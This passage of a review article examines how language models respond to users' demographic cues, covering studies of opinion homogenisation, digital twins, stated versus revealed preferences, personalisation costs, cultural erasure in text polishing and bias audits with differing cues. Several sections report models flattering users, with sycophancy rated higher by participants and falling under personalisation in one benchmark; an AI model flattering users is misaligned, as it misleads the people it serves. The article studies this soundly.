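| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
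| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for the two smallest. (*Whose Norms?* (2026) similarly finds that adding a persona brought Qwen and OLMo closer to people's answers but took GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away.) The two models that started worst gained the most. The best score with a profile, 0.617, is barely above the 0.599 that Qwen2.5-7B got by giving identical answers for all 1,000 people. So the score depends mostly on knowing what people everywhere tend to say and very little on knowing who is answering.

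As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the same group. That person's answers were closer to the centroid than the original person's about half the time. Five models' answers were closer well over half the time, and Llama-3.1-70B's slightly over half the time.

In both model families with two sizes, the larger model homogenised more, with the rate rising from 28.0% to 55.3% in Llama and from 69.4% to 83.2% in Qwen. The larger models were also more accurate with a profile but less accurate without one. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers ask for replication in other families.

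Erratic answers also land far from the centroid, though, so a low rate doesn't show respect for the individual. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B had to rate the Serbian clerk's confidence in elections. After the investment chat, it chose the option that means "a great deal", but its explanation was that it would rate his confidence as "None at all".

### What shuffling the labels can show

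A model might sit close to a group's centroid for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. Perhaps it just likes moderate answers, and those happen to be near everybody's middle. Zhong and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the homogenisation rate with the real groups, say by education.
2. Shuffle the education labels at random among the 1,000 people and calculate the rate again.
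3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times to see which rates occur when the labels mean nothing.
4. Call the real rate significant if it is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The paper also reports a z-score, which is the gap between the real rate and the average shuffled rate, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled rates. Five models passed on all six attributes, with average z-scores between 4.67 and 8.09. Qwen2.5-7B passed on three attributes and Llama-3.1-8B on one.

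This is solid evidence that the five models respond to the labels. It doesn't show how much of the homogenisation the labels cause, because the paper gives the z-scores but not the shuffled rates. A rough calculation suggests they may not cause much of it. If the shuffled rates for GPT-5.1 varied about as much as a rate based on 1,000 independent people would, their standard deviation was around 1.2 percentage points. A z-score of 5.43 would then put the real rate of 80.8% about 7 points above the shuffled average, which would be near 74%. Most of the distance from the 50% baseline would then come from a pull towards the middle of people in general.

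The profile probably causes that general pull, since the paper reports a rate of about 50% when models have no user information. But becoming more like a typical human respondent is different from becoming more like a typical clerical worker.

### The best guess from a profile

Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale of 1 to 10. Their means are 4 and 6, and the variance within each group is 8. The overall mean is 5, and each group's mean is 1 away from it. The law of total variance says that the overall variance is the sum of two parts:

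total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means = 8 + 1 = 9

A system whose only information about a person is their group cannot reduce its average squared error below the variance within that group, which is 8 here. If it guesses c for every member of a group with mean μ, its average squared error is 8 + (c − μ)². This is lowest when c equals μ, so the best guess for each person is the mean of their group.

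| What the system guesses | Average squared error | Variance of the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 9 | 0 |
| The group's mean, 4 or 6 | 8 | 1 |
| An exaggerated mean, 3 or 7 | 9 | 4 |
| The answer of a random member of the group | 16 | 9 |

Across 55 questions like this one, a system that always guesses the group's mean would have a homogenisation rate close to 100%, because its guesses would be almost at the centroid, much closer than real people's answers. Yet this system has no prejudice and makes the best possible use of the information it has. A system that copies a random member would score about 50%, the human baseline, but with twice the error, much like the system that assigned real chilli ratings at random.

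Better information about people doesn't lower the homogenisation rate until that information is nearly complete. If a predictor could explain half of the variation within groups, its guesses would be about 0.7 times as far from the centroid as people's own answers, so most people would still count as homogenised. A perfect predictor would have a rate of zero. The 50% baseline is therefore a poor target for personalisation, and a rate of 80% doesn't by itself show that a model used a profile incorrectly.

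In the example, the groups account for about 11% of the variance. Real profiles often explain no more than that. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) finds that in many language tasks, background variables account for less than 10% of the variation in how people label text, and that adding these variables to a prompt makes little difference when they explain little of the variation. In such cases, a model that guesses well from a profile has to give nearly the same answer for people with similar profiles.

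A group's average answer is the least bad guess about one user, but it is useless as a stand-in for a population because it removes the disagreement that a survey exists to find. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents. The simulated answers also missed the groups' real percentages by an average of 29 points.

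### Where the models do worse than a careful guesser

The law of total variance explains the pull towards the centre, but it does not justify exaggerating the differences between groups. In the table above, a system that guesses 3 for one group and 7 for the other doubles the real gap, and its error is as large as if it had ignored the groups.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much models exaggerate group differences by dividing the distance between two groups' centroids in a model's answers by the same distance in people's answers. An unbiased guesser would score about 1. With profiles, QwQ-32B scored 1.77, Qwen2.5-72B 1.46, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B both 1.40. These four models treated age, class and education as more decisive than they are, which is much stronger evidence of stereotyping than the homogenisation rate. Llama-3.1-70B, at 1.03, barely exaggerated the differences.

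GPT-5.1, the newest of the seven models, scored 0.95. It had one of the highest homogenisation rates, yet it slightly understated the differences between groups. Its results look much like those a cautious statistician would produce from the same profile.

The researchers rely heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 with profiles while it still homogenised 69.4% of people. They conclude that the search for accuracy can't be the cause of the homogenising. The result does count against that innocent explanation for this model, since a good guesser can disregard a profile that doesn't help. However, the model passed the permutation test on only half of the attributes, with an average z-score of 1.66. Its answers moved towards the middle, but it is less clear that this was the middle of the right group. The exaggerated differences are stronger evidence against the innocent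 explanation than the fall in accuracy is.

The word "stereotyping" is also a problem here. Zhong and colleagues use it in the usual sense, which involves disregarding evidence about the individual, but a model given only a profile has no such evidence. Its description of clerical workers can still be false, as it apparently was for several of these models. To test whether a model would stick to that description despite evidence about a particular clerk, someone has to tell it what that clerk thinks.

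### Dialogue and labels

The dialogues look like a way to do that. All seven models homogenised less with them, and the average rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. The researchers argue that a short label triggers a group prototype, while a conversation adds details about the individual to the same facts, such as the topics he raises and how he talks about them.

Those details are fictional, though. The simulated user was given the clerk's profile but not his survey answers, so its remarks about Excel certificates are not evidence of his real views on God or immigration. For four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, accuracy after either kind of dialogue was lower than with no user information at all, when it should have risen if dialogue helped them predict the individual's answers. Their answers moved away from the group's centroid without moving closer to the person's.

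GPT-5.1's rate also depended on the subject of the chat. For the same people, it was 20.7% after career advice and 44.1% after investment advice. It is hard to see why a person's individuality should come through twice as well when they discuss jobs as when they discuss investments.

The two conditions used different instructions too. With a profile, the model was told to act as a chatbot giving personalised responses, which leaves unclear whether it should predict the user's opinion or offer its own. With a dialogue, it was told to adopt the user's perspective. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, show that such wording matters. They measured how far GPT-5.4's answers moved towards those of a country's real survey respondents, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. Telling the model that the user came from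 the country moved its answers 0.007 closer. Asking it to answer as someone from there moved them 0.031 closer, and asking it to predict such a person's answer moved them 0.073 closer.

Instructions can't explain everything, because a further test kept them fixed and cut the career dialogues short, for 200 people and three models:

| Model | Profile | One turn | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
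| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

After one turn, GPT-5.1 homogenised as much as it did with a profile, so changing the instruction made no difference. Between the third and fifth turns, the user added about 78 words on average and its homogenisation rate fell by 57 points. The experiment didn't include a four-turn condition. Such a sudden drop needs to be replicated before anyone builds a product on it.

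A repeat of the comparison used 80 conversations between real people and chatbots. For three of the four models tested, answers were significantly further from the group's centroid after the conversation than with a profile. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Using real conversations addresses the concern that GPT-5 had written the earlier dialogues, but the test still measured distance from the group, not closeness to the person.

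Zhong and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The synthetic dialogues may lack the variety and feeling of real ones, and they cover only two subjects and stop at five turns. GPT-5 may have favoured the closely related GPT-5.1. The questions were all in English. The survey recorded what people were willing to tell an interviewer on one occasion, which may differ from what they believe. Models trained with more attention to individuals could behave differently from these seven.

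### When the model knows what the person thinks

In one small experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the profile along with short statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. They presented these statements as if they came from the chatbot's memory. Homogenisation rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements worked as further clues to the person's group.

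That may be right, but they have good reason to call the test preliminary. It covered one model and kept the profile in the prompt, and the statements were bound to correlate with group membership. They also don't report accuracy for the test. If the statements stopped GPT-5.1 from making wild guesses, its answers could have moved closer to both the centroid and the person, as (2, 4) does in the worked example.

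*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller test on the same survey. The researchers turned the survey's questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days" and gave GPT-4o up to 200 that a person had endorsed. The model then had to predict which statements the same person would choose for 39 other questions. The researchers did this for 800 people, with three different sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first when the options distinguish only the direction of an opinion and then when they also distinguish its degree.

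| Method | Direction only | Every shade |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 personal statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Majority among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7 | 60.6 |

With 200 facts about what a person believes, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. On the finer scale, it even did worse than when it had only demographics. GPT-4o failed to use useful information about the individual, since copying the majority answer of the people with the most similar answers worked far better, and so did a small model trained on other respondents. A profile-only test can't detect this kind of failure, though the failure doesn't prove that GPT-4o fell back on a stereotype.

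Researchers build and marketing firms sell "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people, on the promise that enough personal data will make a model accurate about an individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly with GPT-4.1. It covered 164 outcomes in 19 new studies and scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the scale's length. Twins given all the answers scored 0.748, and twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

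The extra data did help in one respect. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people, which measures whether twins give higher answers for people who actually answer higher. This was 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones. They explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still off by one point for each.

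Zhong and colleagues' accuracy score doesn't detect when a model gives everyone the same answers, because it correlates answers across questions for one person at a time. Such a model can still score well, as Qwen2.5-7B did. Its identical answers would show no correlation if the score compared answers across people instead.

Newer models still get many individual answers wrong. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 could predict the later answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. On questions from the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person and 50.7% with 34 background facts. Giving it a summary of the person's earlier answers, along with the most relevant of those answers, raised the figure to 53.1%.

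Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age group or type of household, so the predictions look fair by the usual comparison between groups. The errors were concentrated among people with rare patterns of answers, whatever group they belonged to. An unusual 30-year-old and an unusual 70-year-old both got worse predictions than more typical people their age, but comparing the average 30-year-old with the average 70-year-old would not have revealed this.

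## Where outputs depart from what users want

A wrong guess about someone's opinions does no harm until a system acts on it. Once it does, it can mishandle the user's identity in at least four ways:

- The system infers the wrong identity. A man named Lee, whose family has farmed in Alabama for generations, asks for holiday recipes and gets dumplings for Lunar New Year.
- The identity is right but has nothing to do with the request. A Muslim accountant asks how depreciation works, and the reply explains it with the resale value of a prayer rug.
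- The identity matters to the request, but the group's average taste is not this user's. A Nigerian woman asks for songs for a family party and gets Afrobeats, but her family dances to country music.
- The user wants the system to consider her identity, and it doesn't. A woman mentions that she keeps halal and gets a recipe for mussels in white wine.

These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can cause another. Better guesses about surnames would help Lee but not the accountant. If an operator stripped names, nationalities and religions from every prompt, both men would get sensible answers, but the answer for the woman who keeps halal could include wine. The Nigerian woman would get the default songs, and Kantharuban and colleagues found that defaults aren't neutral either.

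People seem to distinguish wrong inferences from unwelcome ones. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their chats. Participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were false or distorted, while others were true but the participant wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants were also less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. The sample was small, and regular users are probably more relaxed about such inferences than the general public.

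### Clicks, ratings and instructions

Clicks, ratings, written instructions and considered preferences (what a person would choose after some thought) are all evidence of what a user wants, and they often disagree. Researchers call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those that people report "stated".

Twitter was a good test case because it offered both a timeline ranked by predicted engagement (such as replies and time spent on a post) and a chronological one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected the first ten posts from each person's two timelines. The users saw these posts in mixed order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

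Users rated the posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the political posts it chose lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's choices expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and, among political posts, more hostility to the reader's opponents or allies (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, which is the usual measure of success.

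The differences in what users wanted are small, and the overall difference counts against the idea that engagement ranking simply works against users. But a system that learns only from engagement cannot detect the disagreement about politics. The same could easily happen with culture. For example, a Finn who opens every sauna joke to complain about it looks in the log like someone who loves sauna jokes.

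A drawback of ranking by stated preference is that it may show people fewer posts from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty posts by whether the person wanted more like them, the new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from that side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Civil posts by opponents may have been scarce among only twenty posts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

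In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what chatbot users said they wanted with how they rated chatbots' answers, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. They analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Each person had first said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them.

People who gave a quality high priority didn't give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text measure of that quality, but they did favour answers from models that other participants thought were strong on it. People may therefore know quite well what they want, while engineers' measures fail to capture it. More concrete requests predicted ratings better, since people who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less.

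Participants rated "values" the least important quality on average, at 54 out of 100, and disagreed about it more than about any other. But when they explained why they had chosen a particular answer, they rated values higher, at 67, and factuality lower, at 79 compared with 89 in the general survey. Participants could mark a reason as not applicable, which may have raised the figure for values. Someone who says in a settings menu that values hardly matter may still care about them when a chatbot talks about their family.

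Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general prefer. The median participant had held only six conversations, which provided little to learn from.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the same dataset's participants in September 2025. Each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. The model participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for 72% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, agreed with these explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among four models.

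A user's explicit judgements can conflict with each other. When participants both rated and ranked the four models after the same conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite 69% of the time. Participants also gave higher ratings for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), even after the researchers controlled for answer length. People may enjoy flattery without wanting, on reflection, a chatbot that flatters them. Participants' written instructions were more stable. When shown what they had written two years earlier about ideal AI behaviour, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although nearly half edited it when given the chance.

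### Whether people want their identity used

Few researchers have asked people directly whether they want a system to use their race, religion or culture. Kirk and colleagues came closest when they asked participants how acceptable they found six ways to personalise a chatbot. Methods that rely on users' explicit input, such as ratings or stated preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from other information, including demographics, chat history and psychological traits, averaged 52.5.

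That is a large gap, but the question about demographics lists age, gender and education. Someone may be happy for a chatbot to know that they are 60 but not want it to use the fact that they are Jewish, or the reverse. The original PRISM sample also leans White, Western and English-speaking, so it includes relatively few of the people for whom the question matters most.

Some models in the experiment received a written description of the user, with details such as age, gender and employment. After one reply, participants chose these models 17.7% of the time and the ordinary version 22.0%. The models with descriptions also wrote shorter replies, and most of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, so the result is weak evidence that people dislike answers based on their demographics.

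A survey that asked about religion in general might not help much either. The woman who keeps halal wants her religion to affect a recipe but may not want it to affect salary advice. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that acceptability depends on both the context and what the system has inferred, so a useful survey would have to ask about particular uses.

### Personal details that narrow the answer

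*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISK, a framework for testing what happens when a chatbot has personal details it may not need. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, all of which now have successors. Each model answered under four conditions: the question alone, the question with a user profile, the question with retrieved memories of earlier chats, and the question with both.

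The profiles list ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, economic status, health and emotional state. None covers race, religion or culture, so PRISK shows how models handle personal details in general, and any conclusion about how they would handle ethnicity rests on analogy.

Some failures occur when a model brings in personal details that have little to do with the question. A 23-year-old teaching aide, whose profile mentioned a small inheritance from a grandparent, asked what liquidity means in finance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer with condolences. When a retired police officer asked about GDP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly but then compared it to crime statistics.

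A less visible problem is that a profile can narrow the advice a user gets. To measure this, the researchers put 100 open-ended questions to models on behalf of 50 invented people and pooled all the suggestions for each question. They then marked which suggestions in the pool would be useful to each person, and calculated:

Useful-item recall = useful suggestions the model made / all useful suggestions in the pool

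In one published example, 16 of the 39 suggestions in the pool were useful to the person. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 19 suggestions without the profile and 12 with it. Of those 12, 7 were useful, so its recall with the profile was 7/16, or 0.44.

Recall doesn't measure how well a model leaves out bad suggestions. In this example, 7 of the model's 12 suggestions were useful (58%), compared with 16 of the 39 in the pool (41%), so the model chose better than a random draw. A model that listed all 39 would have a recall of 1, but most people asking for advice don't want that many suggestions.

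The attribute exclusion rate measures whether useful suggestions go missing more often for one group:

Attribute exclusion rate = exclusion rate in the group − exclusion rate among everyone else

The exclusion rate is the share of people for whom a suggestion was useful but missing. If the rate is 0.8 for women and 0.3 for men, the attribute exclusion rate for women is the difference, 0.5. The researchers report that omissions varied with gender, age and physical health, and conclude that personalisation amplifies social stereotypes.

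As defined, though, the rate can be positive without any unequal treatment. Suppose a suggestion would help 8 in 10 women and 4 in 10 men, and the model omits it for half of the people it would help in each group. The exclusion rates are then 0.4 and 0.2, a difference of 0.2, even though women and men who need the suggestion are equally likely to miss it. Dividing by the number of people in each group who need the suggestion would avoid this.

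The table gives averages over the 13 models, calculated from the paper's results for each. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | Question alone | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The paper summarises these results as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. Those figures are percentage-point differences between the first column and the last, not shares of answers that got worse. Recall, for example, fell from 81.3 to 39.6, a loss of about half. The score for irrelevant details starts near 100 because a model can't mention a profile it hasn't seen. Its average also combines very different results from different models. With both profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5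 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

Larger changes in a model's behaviour didn't always come with matching changes in how useful annotators found its answers. The researchers accept that some users would welcome some of these changes, such as a gentler tone for someone in distress. All three scores penalise only excessive personalisation, so a model that ignored a user's halal diet would not be penalised.

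The researchers also told models to consider, before answering, whether the personal details were necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its recall rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. Models can apparently stop mentioning someone's police career fairly easily, but restoring the suggestions that a profile has pushed out is harder. Users are also less likely to complain about missing suggestions, because they never see them.

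### When the request is to polish

When a user asks a model to polish a text, the model seems to have little room to guess about identity, because the user supplies the words. Such requests are common. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) cites estimates that by late 2024, about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of corporate press releases showed signs of language model help.

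*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts each month. It covered more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. The variation declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused it. Variation among the abstracts was already declining, and the amount of AI-written text in the news articles didn't predict the decline.

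The study's best-known result, a fall of 21% to 50% in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a separate experiment with 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote them after neutral requests, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit texts, the variance fell by about 50%, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, which is a drop of about 30% in the standard deviation. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

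The study described in Scimex's press summary *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) found less variation in the complexity of language, which could happen even if the average text became more complex. The summary instead reports that greater use of language models reduced the complexity of language.

Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their texts, and the classifiers did worse on rewritten texts. For age group, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for random guessing. The errors were skewed, with rewritten texts more often attributed to older people, men and Democrats. The traits did not include nationality, ethnicity or religion, so this is evidence about the loss of personal style more than of culture. The researchers note that losing such cues can protect a writer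 from discrimination.

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* tests cultural markers directly. It uses 1,490 texts, of which 951 are in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and the rest are an American baseline. Its main measure is:

Identity erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

The sentence "Kindly do the needful & revert back" contains three markers of Indian English: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If the polished version keeps only "revert back", the rate of markers removed is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67.

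The study's overall average of about 10% probably understates what happens to a phrase like this. When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatically correct text, the five small open models removed 53% of markers (1,657 of 3,120), including 72% of politeness formulas and similar expressions. The paper doesn't reconcile these rates with the 10% average, but one likely reason for the gap is that the average includes many texts with no markers to remove. The paper says every text had at least one marker, but it counts only 624 in total, too few for each of the 951 non-American texts to have one.

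Instructing the model to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average rate of loss from 11.6% to 8.2%, so most of the loss remained. The study involved no human writers, so it can't show which of the lost phrases people would have wanted to keep.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss to request leave. About half worked with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Autocomplete can intervene before the writer has settled on what to say. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested.

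When writers had AI suggestions, the average cosine similarity in meaning between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. Some of that increase would be expected when everyone accepts phrases from the same model, and essays also became more alike within each country. But the suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing.

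The leave request gives the clearest result because it has no festivals or foods to reveal the writer's country. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time for the emails written with suggestions, since 36 of the 65 writers were Indian. The suggestions had therefore removed nearly all the differences the classifier could use, though the samples are small.

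When given AI suggestions, Indian participants still wrote about Diwali and biryani, but in less detail. One essay written without suggestions describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. One written with suggestions also mentions lamps and fireworks, but ends with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas.

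### The case for standard English

Many people use a writing assistant because they want standard English. A Nigerian graduate applying to a bank in London may be glad to have every Nigerian expression removed from the covering letter, and a tool that put them back would be patronising. The prompt in the study of cultural markers asked for more professional text, so a model that replaces "revert back" with "respond" has arguably followed the prompt. Standard wording can also protect a writer from the prejudice of readers who mistake unfamiliar phrases for errors.

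Agarwal and colleagues offer some indirect support. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans. But they also modified suggestions in more of their tasks, and each accepted suggestion gave them a smaller gain in speed. Accepting a suggestion is also behaviour, and it is as ambiguous as a click. A writer may accept a phrase because it is better, because it is good enough, or because it helps them reach the fifty words required for a two-dollar payment.

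The defence works best for corrections, and not all of these changes were corrections. Agarwal and colleagues ran a grammar checker over the essays and found that suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, with no statistically significant reduction for Indians. Better grammar therefore doesn't explain why the Indian essays became more American. "Kindly do the needful" isn't an error in Indian English. It may count against an applicant in London, but it is ordinary courtesy in an email to a supplier in Pune. A request to make the text "more professional" doesn't specify where the email is going.

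## How to measure the loss

A single score can't distinguish between the possible cases when a recipe assistant suggests jollof rice to a user called Ngozi. The assistant may have relied on a narrow idea of what Nigerians eat, or it may have picked the dish by chance, as it might for anyone. In either case, Ngozi may love jollof rice.

Narrowness and inaccuracy are easy to confuse. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' scores for every country were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Suppose surveys put one country at 52 out of 100 and another at 85, and a model gives both 50. Its error is 2 points for the first country and 35 for the second, so it seems accurate about the first even though it hasn't distinguished the two. The study therefore measures each answer's distance from the global average as well as from the real score.

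An audit also has to separate the effect of an identity cue from the effect of ordinary changes in wording. Gan and Dong found that rewording a request changed the recommendations nearly as much as adding an identity cue did. The audit must judge how well a response fits the group separately from how well it fits the person. A difference isn't always harmful, since a user who keeps halal ought to get different recipes.

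| Question | Measure | What to compare with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the outputs too alike? | Variance ratio or normalised entropy | Real members' answers to the same questions | Random answers also look varied |
| Do they match the group? | Distance from the group's average | A recent sample of members | Groups near the middle score well by luck |
| Did the cue change the output? | Drift, minus the Drift from paraphrases | Paraphrases and a neutral added sentence | Doesn't show whether the change was good |
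| Did the output move towards the group's favourites? | SliceShift | The same user's list without the cue | The user may share those favourites |
| Did the model pull people towards their group's middle? | Homogenisation rate | Shuffled group labels | Counts some good guesses as failures |
| Does the output suit this person? | Share of suggestions the person wants, or useful-item recall | The person's own judgements | Recall rewards long lists |
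| Does the system add stock details? | Cultural Flattening Score | The same requests for other places | Can't show which details belong |
| Do people object? | Ratings by the people affected | The same outputs with the cue hidden | Small panels, and real disagreement |

### One group, four kinds of cue

Bias audits often pick one identity cue, such as a name, and treat the result as the model's behaviour towards the whole group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different cue leads to the same conclusion.

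They started with 14,440 requests for advice from users in the United States. The users ask whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request for a job, or whether someone is breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender, and told the models to reply with only "yes", "no" or a dollar figure. They then added four kinds of cue:

- **Name.** A stored note gives the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists of 200.
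- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano rewrote the request in African American English, and a native speaker checked the translations.
- **Earlier chat.** A real conversation by a Black or White American comes before the request. These came from two public datasets.
- **Statement.** A stored note describes the user directly, for example as "a Black male".

Every request appeared with every name, for a total of 14.8 million prompts. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which now have successors.

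For each request, the researchers subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one. They then correlated these shifts across requests. If two cues conveyed only that the user was Black, both should shift the answers in much the same way.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, different name lists | 0.99 |
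| Same group, earlier chats from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The way a user's race came up therefore affected the answers more than which race it was.

The models could have treated Black and White users unequally despite the correlation of 0.98, because a constant gap doesn't lower a correlation. Suppose a stored White name changes three salary recommendations by +$2,000, +$5,000 and −$1,000, while a Black name changes them by +$1,000, +$4,000 and −$2,000. The correlation is exactly 1, but the recommendation for the Black user is $1,000 lower every time. The two sets of changes may be similar because the stored note alters the prompt whatever name it contains.

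To find such gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, for each cue in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues put the ratio on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users got a "yes" about 4% less often than White users with one cue and about 2% more often with another. Cues also gave opposite results for gender in eight of nine combinations.

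The researchers then used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with that reference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

Some of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is. GPT-5.2's salary ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018, so its "reversal" is between almost no gap and a gap of 1.8%. Three of the seven or eight estimates in each combination come from name lists, which biases the majority direction towards the results for names and may partly explain why those results rarely differed from it. Dialect's low correlation could be partly noise, since each request had only one dialect version but 100 Black names to average over. Earlier chats don't have that problem, but their correlation with other kinds of cue was still only about 0.7.

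Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the results either. When the researchers repeated a sample of GPT-5.2's answers five times, the differences between cues were at least five times as large as the variation between runs. Average salary recommendations in that sample ranged from $81,700 to $93,600, depending on the cue.

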